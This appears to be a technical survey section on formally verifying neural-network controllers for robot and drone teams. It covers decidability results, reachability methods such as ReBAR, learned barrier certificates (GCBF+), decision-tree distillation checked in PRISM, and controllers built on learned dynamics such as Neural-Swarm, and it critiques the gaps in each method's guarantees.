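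Their networks add up the neighbours' numbers directly, whereas an interaction network first passes each pair through an edge network. The undecidability result also holds for interaction networks, because an edge network can copy the neighbour's numbers. The decidability argument should hold too, since each fixed arrangement still gives an ordinary ReLU network. It should also cover a pair of nearby robots, because their two outputs together depend on a limited number of other robots.

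### Networks with rounded numbers

Real computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits, and a network designed for such arithmetic is called quantized. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) showed that rounding makes the problem decidable for the graph networks they studied. PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains both NP and coNP, and most complexity theorists believe it is larger than either. Verifying a quantized graph network over all graphs is therefore probably harder than verifying one ordinary ReLU network.

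A later paper, *Verifying Graph Neural Networks with Readout is Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025), studies quantized networks that also use a sum over the whole graph. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NEXP-complete for these networks, and deciding whether they are safe is coNEXP-complete. As with exact numbers, sums over the whole graph make verification harder. Both problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so rounding makes verification decidable but still impractical in general.

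### Temporal logic for neural agents

The results on graph networks concern a single pass. Another line of research studies what several agents do over time, with requirements written in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, 2023) surveys the methods that a group at Imperial College London has developed for this purpose.

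The group's early work dealt with a single neural agent in an environment that responds to each action in exactly one way, and a later model allowed several possible responses. Reachability is undecidable here too without a time limit, so the group restricted its formulas to a fixed number of steps. Kouvaros reports that verification is then in coNEXP. Simple safety within k steps is easier because a counterexample is one starting state and one sequence of responses, which makes the problem coNP-complete, like verification of a single network.

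The method translates the agent, the environment and the formula into mixed-integer linear programs. The group tested it on VerticalCAS, a collision avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend. VerticalCAS has nine networks with 100 ReLUs each, and the previous advisory determines which network it uses. The pilot can respond to an advisory with one of up to three accelerations, so ten one-second steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of responses.

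The tool checked whether the two aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height after each of the first ten steps. When the ownship started with a descent of 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a sequence that left only 97.7 feet between them after three steps. This would not yet be a collision, because the aircraft would keep their horizontal separation for another 22 seconds. Only the ownship has a neural network, while the other aircraft flies level.

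### Two aircraft with their own networks

In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) gave each aircraft its own collision avoidance networks. Each agent in their model consists of a neural network that interprets its surroundings and a conventional program that determines which actions are allowed. For an aircraft, the networks produce the advisory and the program describes how the pilot may respond.

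Their logic can express what some agents are able to achieve whatever the others do, for example that the ownship has a strategy that guarantees a safe distance after k steps. Such requirements combine "there is" with "for every", like those mentioned earlier. Akintunde and colleagues proved that checking such requirements over a bounded number of steps is decidable, at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, and in coNEXP. Its exact complexity remains open.

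The lower bound comes from a game in which two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false. One tries to make the formula true and the other tries to make it false. Deciding whether the first player can always win is PSPACE-complete. The steps of a multi-agent system can represent the turns, and a ReLU network can evaluate the formula at the end, using gadgets like those in the NP-completeness proof.

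Akintunde and colleagues again used mixed-integer linear programs and proved that the translation is sound and complete. But a yes answer to a question about strategies means only that the ownship's pilot can respond to the advisories in a way that avoids a collision. The pilot may respond differently, so for certification one would usually want to know that every permitted response is safe.

### Agents with memory

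A recurrent network has a memory, so it can take into account that a car was signalling two seconds ago, unlike a policy that responds only to its current input. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) verified groups of such agents against formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describe what must hold along each possible sequence of states. They proved that verification is decidable for formulas with a time limit and undecidable in general without one.

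Their method first tries bound propagation, carrying the bounds on the memory from step to step. One of their examples shows how this can go wrong. A small network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and computes

y1 = ReLU(x2 − x1), y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), z' = ReLU(y1 − y2 + z)

where z is the memory and starts at 0. Bounding each unit separately gives y1 ≤ 1 and y2 ≥ 0, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at every step and reaches 3 after three steps. In fact, y1 can never exceed y2, so z always stays at 0.

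If the bounds are too loose, the method switches to an exact mixed-integer linear program that covers all the steps, but still uses the bounds to simplify it. In the example, the bounds show that x1 + x2 is never negative, so the second ReLU is always on and needs no 0/1 variable. In a test with a simulated lunar lander over ten steps, this combination took 396 to 553 seconds per query, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the exact program alone.

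Hosseini and colleagues can also settle some questions that have no time limit, using two searches that don't always succeed. The first is for a path that returns to an earlier state. If the agent has not reached its target on this loop or on the way to it, it may repeat the loop forever, so "eventually reaches the target" is false. The second, which can prove that a system is always safe, is for a set of safe states that no step can leave, as described earlier.

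Hosseini and colleagues proved in this way that one policy keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart forever. The policy has two recurrent layers of 16 units, and each of its four queries took between 5 and 12 seconds. For another policy, with a single layer of 32 units, one query took 7,571 seconds and two others timed out after 10,000. The two policies have the same number of recurrent units, so in this case network size clearly does little to predict running time. The proofs cover a simplified cart because the method requires piecewise-linear functions, and the trigonometric functions in the original simulation had to be approximated.

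Their multi-agent test was much smaller than a real traffic scene. It had two agents and two landmarks, or four of each, and the agents could start anywhere in a square. Each agent's policy had two recurrent layers of eight units and took the positions of all the agents and landmarks as input, which is 8 numbers for two agents and 16 for four. The formulas had time limits of up to nine steps, and the running time grew almost exponentially with the limit. Although the agents' task includes avoiding collisions, the verified properties only concern whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there or keeps returning to one.

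### Groups of unknown size

For agents without neural networks, researchers can sometimes prove a property for every group size at once. Their main tool is the cutoff, a group size large enough to represent all larger groups. If the cutoff is four, for example, they only need to check groups of up to four agents.

Suppose each robot has a few possible states and reacts only to whether at least one other robot is sending a distress signal. It makes no difference whether one robot or fifty send it, so beyond a certain group size, called a cutoff, additional robots cannot cause new behaviour. Kouvaros reports that cutoffs always exist in the research group's model of identical agents that all act at the same time. Some other kinds of system have no cutoff, and the general problem is undecidable. He considers most of these exceptions impractical, because they involve cycles whose number of repetitions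 depends on the exact number of agents.

The group's tool, MCMAS-P, used these methods to verify algorithms that make robots gather in one place or search for food, for swarms of any size. The group also developed a way to compute the largest proportion of faulty robots that a swarm can tolerate. But these robots follow programmed rules, and in 2023 Kouvaros still listed verifying unlimited numbers of neural agents as future work.

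A year later, *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, by Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, presented a model for this case. All agents are copies of one template, which combines a neural network for perception with a conventional program for choosing actions. Besides verification, the paper covers how to identify emergent properties, which appear only once a group is large enough. In a shorter paper on the same work, Kouvaros, Botoeva and Bonis-Campbell (2024) point out that no earlier method could handle an unlimited number of neural agents. Their method replaces the infinite family of systems with an abstraction.

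It is less clear whether cutoffs could work for the graph networks that engineers train on traffic or swarms. These networks usually add up their messages, so fifty neighbours have a different effect from one, and the distress-signal argument no longer applies. A network that takes the largest message instead of the sum would be closer to that example, because a duplicate message would change nothing. But its messages could still take infinitely many values, so this alone would not guarantee a cutoff. Limiting the number of neighbours is a more direct solution, at least for properties of a single robot over a few steps.

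## Robot teams with learned policies: three ways to check for collisions

Verifying a whole robot team at once would require a single query covering every robot's policy and position at every time step. Three papers try to avoid such a query. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) checks two robots at a time, one step at a time. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to certify that a group of any size is safe. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) replaces the policies with decision trees and checks the trees. All three assume the physics is known, so only the policies are learned.

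### Working backwards from a collision

Computing reachable sets forwards from the starting states works badly for robots that are good at avoiding each other. If a robot drives towards a parked one and may pass it on either side, its possible positions form two clusters, one on each side. A convex over-approximation (one without dents or holes) has to include everything between the clusters, including the parked robot, so the tool cannot rule out a collision.

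Dong and colleagues start from the collision and look for the states that lead to it one step later. Their algorithm, ReBAR, works with the position of robot 2 relative to robot 1, p = p2 − p1. In these coordinates the collision set C is a fixed shape around zero, wherever on the floor the robots meet. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Choose a set of directions a in the plane.
2. For each direction, find the smallest value b of a·p among all states from which the two policies cause a collision at the next step. This is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), with a 0/1 variable for each unstable ReLU in the policies.
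3. Each answer gives a half-plane, a·p ≥ b. The intersection of the half-planes is a polygon D, which contains every relative position that can lead to a collision.
4. Check whether D lies inside C.

If it does, only robots that are already colliding can collide at the next step. By induction, robots that start apart stay apart at every later step. This assumes that the robots never leave the region that the MILPs searched.

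In a one-dimensional example, robot 1 is parked at 0 and robot 2 moves from position p to p/2 + 1 at each step, which takes it towards 2. The robots collide if p is between −1 and 1, and robot 2's next position is in this range if p is between −4 and 0. If p is at least −1 throughout the search region, D runs from −1 to 0, which is inside C, so the system is safe. If the region extends left to −4 or beyond, D runs from −4 to 0 and the proof fails, as it should, because a robot at −3 moves to −0.5 and hits the parked one.

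The robots' dynamics must be linear, and the proof covers only the end of each time step. In the main experiment, C is the square where both coordinates of p lie between −1 and 1, and each robot can move by up to 1 in each coordinate per step. The relative position could therefore change from (1.1, 0) to (0, 1.1) in one step. Both points are outside the square, but the straight line between them passes through (0.55, 0.55), where the robots overlap.

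### Measurement error and the online check

The policies in ReBAR take measured positions as input, which may differ from the true ones by up to a fixed amount in each coordinate. The MILP includes this error as another unknown, so the solver searches for the worst combination of positions and error. But both policies receive the same measurement, while two real robots with their own sensors would have different measurement errors.

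If D is not inside C, it can still be used to warn of collisions while the robots are moving. Their exact relative position is uncertain, but it lies within a known region. A small linear program checks whether this region overlaps D. If there is no overlap, the robots will not collide at the next step. The program contains no neural network, so it takes about 1.4 milliseconds. To look further ahead, ReBAR can treat D as the new collision set, compute the states that lead to it, and repeat the process. Dong and colleagues did this for five steps.

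### Robots that imitate a collision-avoidance rule

The main experiment used Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles (RVO), a conventional algorithm in which each robot picks a velocity to avoid hitting the others. Dong and colleagues trained two networks to imitate it, using a million examples from a 10-by-10 square. Each robot had a radius of 0.5 and its own goal. The networks copied RVO closely, with a mean squared error of 0.001.

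ReBAR nevertheless failed to prove the pair safe. With position errors of up to 0.5, as large as a robot's radius, D extended beyond C, particularly where robot 2 is to the lower right of robot 1. Robot 2's goal is to the upper left of robot 1's, so from there the robots tend to get in each other's way. All the colliding states found in two million random simulations were inside D.

Dong and colleagues conclude that ReBAR found unsafe cases that sampling had missed. They may be right, but D is an over-approximation, so some or all of the additional states could be harmless.

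Computing D took about 11 seconds, or about 10 in a version where the networks control acceleration. For the RVO pair, the guarantee comes from the online check and covers one step at a time. In one test the check ruled out a collision for a whole region of possible positions, and in another it correctly raised an alarm. The check does not specify what the robots should do after an alarm. The only system the paper reports as safe for all time has one moving robot and one stationary robot.

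### From pairs to a group

Every collision involves a pair of robots, so a group is safe if every pair in it is safe. But verifying two robots alone isn't enough, because a third could make one of them swerve into the other. Dong and colleagues' policies take the positions of the whole group as input, and the MILP for each pair lets the other robots be anywhere in the search region. A proof for the pair therefore holds whatever the others do. However, the MILP also covers arrangements that would never occur in practice, which can make D larger and the proof harder to obtain.

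Dong and colleagues tested groups of two to ten robots, whose policies had two hidden layers of 20 units each. Checking each pair of robots took between 201 and 322 seconds. The largest group has 45 pairs, which take about five minutes to check in parallel, or about four hours one after another. This experiment is evidence about running time, not safety, because they had not trained the robots to avoid each other. A hundred robots would form 4,950 pairs, and policies that read every robot's position would have to be retrained for the larger group.

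ReBAR solves the NP-complete query, but only for two small networks and a single step. Dividing the group into pairs extends the result to the other robots, and induction extends it to the remaining time steps, provided that D is inside C.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B whose sign separates the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues use three conditions in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020). In these conditions, f gives the rate at which the state changes and π is the policy.

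1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B(x) = 0, B is decreasing: ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) < 0.

The system can reach an unsafe state only if B goes from negative to positive, which the third condition rules out.

For example, suppose a car controls its speed so that the gap g to the car in front changes at 10 − g metres per second. The car starts at least 8 metres behind, and a gap of 2 metres or less is unsafe. Then B(g) = 5 − g is a barrier certificate, because B is at most −3 at the start, at least 3 in the unsafe region, and decreasing wherever it equals 0. That happens only at a gap of 5 metres, where the gap is growing by 5 metres per second.

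A certificate covers unlimited time without unrolling, so it avoids the errors that accumulate in reachable sets. But certificates are hard to find, and for complicated systems researchers increasingly train a neural network to serve as B.

### Why a learned certificate needs its own proof

A trained B is only a candidate until someone proves that it meets the conditions in every state. Checking the first condition means finding out whether any input in the starting region makes the network's output positive. This is a verification query, so it is NP-complete for ReLU networks in general. The third condition is usually harder to check because it combines the slope of B, the policy and the physics.

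Zhao and colleagues trained a policy and a certificate together for a car that follows a straight line at constant speed. The state consists of the car's distance from the line and the error in its direction. The policy has 5 ReLUs, and the certificate has 10 hidden units with a smoothed ReLU, because the certificate must have a slope everywhere for the third condition. They sampled the state space on a grid of 65,536 points and trained until the loss was zero.

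The first candidate had zero training loss on a dense grid, with only two state variables, but it still failed formal verification. Zhao and colleagues then trained with a stricter version of the third condition, which required B to decrease at a rate of at least 0.01 near the boundary. The solver proved that the new certificate met all three conditions.

Other researchers have built verifiers specifically for this kind of network, such as the ones in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) and *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025).

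### One certificate for a group of any size

Zhang and colleagues extended the idea to groups with what they call a graph control barrier function (GCBF). This is a function h that takes the states of one robot and its neighbours within a sensing radius. The sign is reversed, so h ≥ 0 marks the states it certifies. The main condition is that every robot's h satisfies

dh/dt + α·h ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant, set to 1 in most of their experiments. When h is large it may decrease, but only in proportion to its size, and when it reaches 0 it cannot decrease any further.

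Two more conditions require that a neighbour exactly at the sensing radius has no effect on h or its slope. Otherwise h could suddenly become negative when another robot comes into range.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if h meets these conditions, and no collision can occur while every robot has h ≥ 0, then a group in which every robot starts with h ≥ 0 will never have a collision. The main condition keeps h from becoming negative while each robot's neighbours stay the same. When the neighbours change, h does not jump, so the same argument applies to the new neighbours. The result holds for any number of robots because each h depends on a limited number of neighbours. The decidability result for graph networks relies on a similar limit.

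### What GCBF+ leaves unproved

The theorem applies only if h meets these conditions, and Zhang and colleagues did not prove that their trained network does. Their training method, GCBF+, penalises violations at sampled states. It labels a state as safe if a simulation from that state stays free of collisions for a limited number of steps (32 in most of their test environments).

| Claim | Evidence |
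|---|---|
| A valid h keeps a group of any size safe | Proof |
| The trained h meets the main condition | Training loss at sampled states |
| Neighbours at the sensing radius have no effect | Measurements along simulated paths |
| The trained policy avoids most collisions in large groups | Simulation |

The third claim can only be approximately true. The network weights its neighbours with a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1. As a neighbour approaches the sensing radius, its weight gets close to zero but never reaches zero.

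Zhang and colleagues trained with 8 robots and tested with up to 1,024. They report a safety rate (the share of robots that never collide during a test) of over 80% with more than 1,000 robots. At exactly 80%, about 200 of 1,024 robots would collide. The area stayed the same as the number of robots grew, so these tests were extremely crowded. With more space, over 98% of 1,024 robots reached their goals without a collision, even with 128 obstacles. Six real drones swapped places in 32 trials without a collision.

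The simulated collisions don't contradict the theorem. The trained h may violate the conditions, or the robots may have started outside the certified states. The theorem also assumes continuous time, whereas most of the simulations advance in steps of 0.03 seconds. When Zhang and colleagues tested a hand-designed method with a published safety proof, it too had a few collisions, which they attribute to the time steps.

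They call formal verification of their networks "difficult, if not impossible", and cite the NP-completeness theorem. The size of the query is a more convincing reason than the theorem. In their two-dimensional tests, the sensing radius is ten times a robot's radius, so roughly a hundred robots fit within range without touching. If each has a position and a velocity in two dimensions, h has about 400 inputs. The network uses 1,280 hidden units per neighbour, or about 128,000 in total. An ACAS Xu network has 5 inputs and 300 ReLUs. A proof would also have to cover the neighbours' policies, which depend on neighbours of their own.

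GCBF+ therefore removes group size and time from the problem but leaves a large verification query unsolved. In their survey, Garg and colleagues, who include several of the GCBF+ researchers, similarly conclude that learned certificates in general provide safety guarantees in theory but not in practice. A follow-up paper, *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025), is designed for systems with discrete time steps and unknown dynamics. Discrete time brings the theory closer to the simulations, but a formal proof would still need a model of the dynamics.

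### Decision trees in place of networks

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple tests, such as whether the nearest drone is less than three cells away. Farooq and Iqbal trained trees to copy the neural policies of a drone team, a process called distillation. Their trees have about 1,800 end points, or leaves, each with one preferred action. A program can go through every leaf, whereas a ReLU network can have exponentially many linear pieces.

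Farooq and Iqbal's drones move on a 20-by-20 grid and try to capture three fixed targets within 200 steps. At each step a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it can send nearby drones one of 128 messages. The researchers recorded 100,000 decisions by the networks and trained one tree per drone. On 20,000 other decisions, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. This figure was 78.2% with only the raw observations as input, and it rose when the researchers added features such as distances and summaries of the messages.

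They then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. Model checking goes through all possible executions of a discrete model and either confirms a property or finds an execution that violates it (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). PRISM also computes probabilities. In the model, the drones start in random positions, and each leaf occasionally chooses a random action instead of its preferred one, to represent cases that the tree gets wrong.

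A model of all the drones together would be too large, so Farooq and Iqbal also check pairs. They compute the probability that each pair collides and add the results, which gives an upper bound on the team's collision probability if the individual probabilities are correct. Whereas Dong and colleagues allow the other drones to behave in any way, Farooq and Iqbal replace them with a statistical model based on 1,000 simulated runs, so each pair's probability is itself an estimate.

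### The results for five and seven drones

With five drones, the model satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. The estimated probability of a collision during a run was 0.3%, below the 1% threshold. The model failed two performance properties. The drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs instead of the required 50%, and they did not divide up their roles as often as required. The analysis took 52 minutes.

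With seven drones, the collision bound was 0.41% and the analysis took almost four hours. Farooq and Iqbal estimate that each pair's probability could be wrong by up to 0.08 percentage points. For 21 pairs this adds up to 1.68 points, which would raise the total to 2.09%, so they are mistaken when they write that it would still be well below 1%. Even the five-drone result would rise to 1.1% with the same error for each of its 10 pairs.

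The definition of a collision is also narrow. Two drones collide only if they occupy the same cell at the end of a step, so neighbouring drones that swap cells do not count as colliding, although real drones doing this would probably hit each other. A collision probability of 0.3% still means about one collision in 330 runs.

### Why 97.9% agreement is not enough

The PRISM results apply to the trees, not to the networks that fly the drones. A tree and its network agree on 97.9% of decisions, so they disagree about four times in a run of 200 steps. If the disagreements were independent, only 1.4% of a drone's runs would have none. After a disagreement, the network may take the drone to states that the tree would never have reached.

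Farooq and Iqbal state the best general bound they have. If the tree's collision probability is p, the disagreement rate is ε and a run has H steps, the network's collision probability is at most

p + H·ε

With their numbers, the bound is 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2, or 420%. They point out that this is useless because no probability can exceed 100%. To keep the bound below 1%, the disagreement rate would have to be below 0.0035%, or 1/600 of the measured rate.

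The average can also hide errors in the rare states close to a collision. Farooq and Iqbal found that only 7% of the disagreements occurred within two cells of another drone, and they think this is why the safety results transfer well. But that is still about 1.5 close-range disagreements in a full run with five drones.

They also ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and found a collision rate of 0.2%, close to the trees' 0.3%. This is good evidence that drones using the networks rarely collide under the test conditions, but it would be just as good without the trees because it comes from testing the networks directly. The trees are more useful for inspecting how the drones make decisions. Farooq and Iqbal describe their result as the verification of an abstraction, with no proven bound for the networks.

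Distillation therefore replaces a hard query about the network with an easier one about the tree. To extend the proof to the network, one would have to find every state in which the two disagree, or at least show that no disagreement leads to a collision. For each leaf, this means checking whether any input that reaches it makes the network choose a different action, which is again a verification query about the network.

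## Learned dynamics inside a controller: exact encoding and bounded networks

The three methods for robot teams assume that the physics is known and verify the robots' decisions. If a controller relies on a learned dynamics model, a wrong prediction can make it choose a dangerous action even when its decision procedure is correct. Researchers have tried two designs. One encodes the whole network exactly and solves a mixed-integer program before every action. The other limits how steeply the network's output can change and derives a guarantee from that limit.

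### Solving a mixed-integer program at every step

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Safe Control with Neural Network Dynamic Models*, consider a vehicle that has to follow a reference path without entering forbidden states. Their ReLU network f predicts how fast the state changes, so the next state is

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k), u(k))·dt

where dt is the length of a time step. A function φ, the safety index, is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative in safe ones. At each step, the controller looks for the action that brings the predicted next state as close as possible to the reference, subject to

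φ(x(k+1)) ≤ max(0, φ(x(k)) − γ·dt)

A vehicle in a safe state therefore has to stay safe. If a vehicle is in an unsafe state, φ has to fall at a rate of at least γ until the vehicle is safe again.

The program represents each unstable ReLU with a 0/1 variable, as verifiers do. Wei and Liu also replace φ with a linear approximation around the current state and add a margin to cover the resulting error.

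This problem is easier than verification in two respects. A verification query covers every state in X, whereas the controller starts from one known state, so only the action can vary. The controller also needs just one action with a safe predicted outcome, and a single run of the network can check a candidate. Finding such an action can still take exponential time in the worst case, but the solver can stop as soon as it has one, even if another action would follow the reference more closely.

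### A safety index that leaves time to brake

The obvious index for avoiding an obstacle is d_min − d, the minimum safe distance minus the actual distance. It fails because a vehicle can be far from the obstacle and already too fast to stop, so that no action satisfies the constraint a moment later. Wei and Liu therefore include v, the rate at which the distance is growing:

φ = d_min^α₁ − d^α₁ − α₂·v + β

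For example, let α₁ and α₂ be 1, β be 0 and d_min be 5 metres. A vehicle 12 metres from the obstacle has a simple index of −7 at any speed. Its new index is −3 if it approaches at 4 metres per second and +3 at 10 metres per second, so the controller has to brake earlier.

An evolutionary search chooses α₁, α₂ and β by repeatedly trying random candidates and keeping those that leave the fewest states without a safe action. For the best candidate, Wei and Liu found a safe action in all 40,000 sampled states around an obstacle.

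The requirement that every state has a safe action is not an ordinary verification query. Wei and Liu prove that checking sampled states is enough if the samples are sufficiently dense and each satisfies the constraint with a margin. But their 40,000 samples in a four-dimensional state space are only about 14 per dimension, and halving the spacing would take 16 times as many. They don't report the Lipschitz constants needed to tell whether the samples were dense enough. Their proof also uses the index at the nearest sample instead of the index at the state itself, so with short time steps the margin has to be nearly twice as large as they state. *Real-Time Safe Control of Neural Network Dynamic Models with Sound Approximation* (Hu, Lan and Liu, 2024) includes the missing term in its version of the proof.

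Another condition in the proof causes more trouble. To guarantee that the vehicle never crosses the minimum distance, it requires at least

α₂ < β / (2M)

where M is the fastest rate at which the state can change. The search chose α₂ = 4.107 and β = 0.447, which satisfy this only if M is below about 0.054. The test vehicle can move at 2 units per second, so the published proof does not cover the index that Wei and Liu tested. The index may still be safe, because the condition rests on a crude estimate of how much can change in one time step. They also checked that the index satisfies an earlier design rule, which guarantees that a safe action exists in two-dimensional collision avoidance.

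### Solve times and results

The test vehicle has four state variables and two controls. Wei and Liu trained three networks to predict its motion and measured the average time to compute one action.

| Hidden layers | ReLUs | Time per action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 50 | 100 | 0.36 s |
| 2 layers of 100 | 200 | 0.84 s |
| 3 layers of 50 | 150 | 1.24 s |

The third network took longest although it has fewer ReLUs than the second, so the time depends on depth as well as size. Times also varied between experiments, and a network with the second architecture took 1.65 seconds in a separate comparison of network sizes. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 25 metres in 0.84 seconds. Only networks with a single hidden layer of up to 100 ReLUs were fast enough for a controller that acts ten times per second.

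The exact method followed the reference with an average error below 10⁻⁸. Trying 100,000 random actions at each step gave an error of 0.012 and took 10 seconds with the 200-ReLU network. A general-purpose nonlinear solver took 0.04 seconds, but its error was 1.85.

In 100 random collision-avoidance tasks, the vehicle with the learned index never collided and always had a safe action. With a hand-tuned index, it ran out of safe actions in 11 tasks. With the simple distance index, it failed all 100, and Wei and Liu attribute this partly to the starting states they chose. In 100 tasks where the vehicle had to follow a target at a safe distance, it succeeded in 100% with the learned index, 82% with the hand-tuned index and 43% with the distance index.

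In all these tests, the network also stood in for the real vehicle, so its predictions were correct by definition. Wei and Liu did this to test the controller separately from the model, and they say safety violations may occur if the model doesn't match the true dynamics. The tests also involve little interaction. The obstacles do not react to the vehicle, and with several obstacles, a safe action is guaranteed only if at most one is critical at a time. In dense traffic, a car may have to watch the car ahead and the car beside it at once.

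Hu and colleagues made the method faster by removing the 0/1 variables. They bound each unstable ReLU from above with a polynomial curve. If the ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, the usual straight-line relaxation allows an output of up to 1/2 at z = 0, while their second-degree curve, ((z + 1)/2)², allows only 1/4.

The controller then uses a range for the next state instead of an exact prediction, and every state in that range must satisfy the constraint. Hu and colleagues report that this is 10 to 100 times faster than mixed-integer programming, but the controller may reject actions that the exact method would accept.

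### Learning the forces between drones

A group at the California Institute of Technology developed the second design to let small drones fly close together. The air a drone pushes downwards, called downwash, pushes on any drone below it. Earlier work therefore kept drones of this type, which measure 9 centimetres between rotors, at least 60 centimetres apart vertically. Yet when two drones hover 30 centimetres apart, the downwash force is only about 9 grams, which the lower drone's motors can easily counter if its controller accounts for it.

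Shi, Hönig and colleagues (2020), in *Neural-Swarm*, kept the standard equations for a drone's motion and trained a network to predict only the missing force. For drone i, the prediction has the form

force = ρ(Σ_j g(x_ij))

where x_ij contains neighbour j's position and velocity relative to drone i, and g and ρ are small ReLU networks. As in Battaglia and colleagues' interaction network, the sum makes the order of the neighbours irrelevant. Because ρ is nonlinear, the combined effect of two neighbours can differ from the sum of their separate effects, as it does in real flight.

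The network g has 105 ReLUs and ρ has 120. With five drones, each prediction takes 4 × 105 + 120 = 540 ReLU evaluations, or 2,700 for the whole group at each time step. Encoding all of these exactly would give a much larger program than the one for a 200-ReLU network, which took Wei and Liu's method 0.84 seconds on a 24-core computer. In Shi and colleagues' method, each drone runs its networks on the current measurements instead of searching over the networks' inputs. Running them takes less than 4 milliseconds on a small on-board chip for up to six neighbours.

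### How the layers bound the network

The guarantee relies on the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices.

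Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1), h2 = ReLU(x2), y = 3·h1 + 4·h2

The first layer stretches x1 by 2 and leaves x2 unchanged, so its norm is 2. The second layer has weights 3 and 4, so its norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The output can therefore change by at most 2 × 5 = 10 per unit of change in the input.

The true constant is smaller. With both ReLUs on, y = 6·x1 + 4·x2, whose steepest slope is √(6² + 4²) ≈ 7.2, and the other on/off patterns are less steep. But finding this value required checking the patterns, and a larger network can have exponentially many, while the product needs only one number per layer.

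During training, spectral normalization rescales every layer after each update so that the product of the layers' norms equals a chosen limit. If the limit in the example is 4, each of the two layers gets a norm of √4 = 2. The first layer already has this norm. The second layer's weights are multiplied by 2/5, which changes them to 1.2 and 1.6. The network's true constant is then about 2.9.

Shi and colleagues apply this to both g and ρ. If each has a limit of 2, moving one neighbour by 1 centimetre changes the sum by at most 2 and the predicted force by at most 4, in the network's units. If 15 neighbours each move by 1 centimetre, the force can change by up to 60. The architecture accepts any number of drones, but this bound grows with each additional neighbour.

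### From a bounded network to a bounded tracking error

Each drone's controller calculates the thrust it needs to follow its planned path and corrects it for the predicted force. Any error in the prediction pushes the drone off the path. The controller also adds up past deviations over time, which cancels any constant error, so only changes in the error matter. Shi and colleagues prove that if the prediction error changes at a rate of at most D, the drone's distance from its path eventually falls to at most

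D / (λ²·K)

where λ and K are settings of the controller. With D = 0.1 newtons per second, λ = 4 per second and K = 0.1 kilograms per second, for example, the limit is about 6 centimetres. A model whose error changes half as fast would halve this.

The Lipschitz constant limits how fast the prediction can change as the drones move. But the prediction error is the difference between the predicted and the true force, and no property of the network limits how fast the true force changes. The theorem therefore assumes a value for D. *Neural-Swarm2* (Shi, Hönig and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with drones of two sizes, says that one can derive such limits from the Lipschitz constant. This requires a fixed number of drones and standard assumptions about how the training data are distributed.

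### What happened in flight

In the first paper's main test, drones flew at different heights and swapped sides, so they were all briefly stacked 20 to 25 centimetres apart. The table shows the largest height error of any drone, in centimetres, over six swaps.

| Controller | 2 drones | 3 drones | 4 drones | 5 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned model | 9.4 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 31.4 |
| Trained on 2 drones | 2.7 | 15.0 | 29.4 | – |
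| Trained on 3 drones | 2.6 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 15.9 |
| Trained on 4 drones | 2.4 | 6.1 | 10.2 | 15.0 |

The models trained on three or four drones also helped larger groups. The model trained on two drones did worse than no model when three or four flew together, because its training data never included the combined downwash of several neighbours. Spectral normalization did not prevent this, because a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee that a network is accurate.

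The motors were sometimes too weak to produce the thrust the controller commanded. The proof assumes they can always produce it, so it does not cover those moments.

In the second paper, 16 drones flew along three intertwined rings with vertical distances as small as 24 centimetres. The learned model reduced one drone's largest height error from 15 to 10 centimetres. Shi and colleagues note that the predictions were less accurate here because the training flights included at most two neighbours, while this flight had up to 15. They also used the model to plan paths that keep the predicted forces within set limits. In simulations, paths planned without it sometimes produced forces nearly twice the limit.

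### What the second design gives up

The first design checks a safety condition before each action. The second comes with a proof that a drone ends up close to its planned path, which does not by itself guarantee that the drone avoids every forbidden state. Staying close to planned paths can guarantee separation between drones if the paths are far enough apart. For example, if two planned paths are always at least 24 centimetres apart and each drone stays within 10 centimetres of its path, the drones stay at least 4 centimetres apart. But the theorem limits the error only in the long run, so a collision can happen before the error has settled.

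Limiting the Lipschitz constant also restricts what the network can learn. A force that rises by 9 grams over 5 centimetres has a slope of 180 grams per metre, so a network limited to 100 grams per metre would have to smooth out the rise. The restriction is often tighter than the stated limit, because the product of the norms overestimates the network's steepest slope. In the two-layer example, limiting the product to 4 produced a network whose slope never exceeds 2.9.

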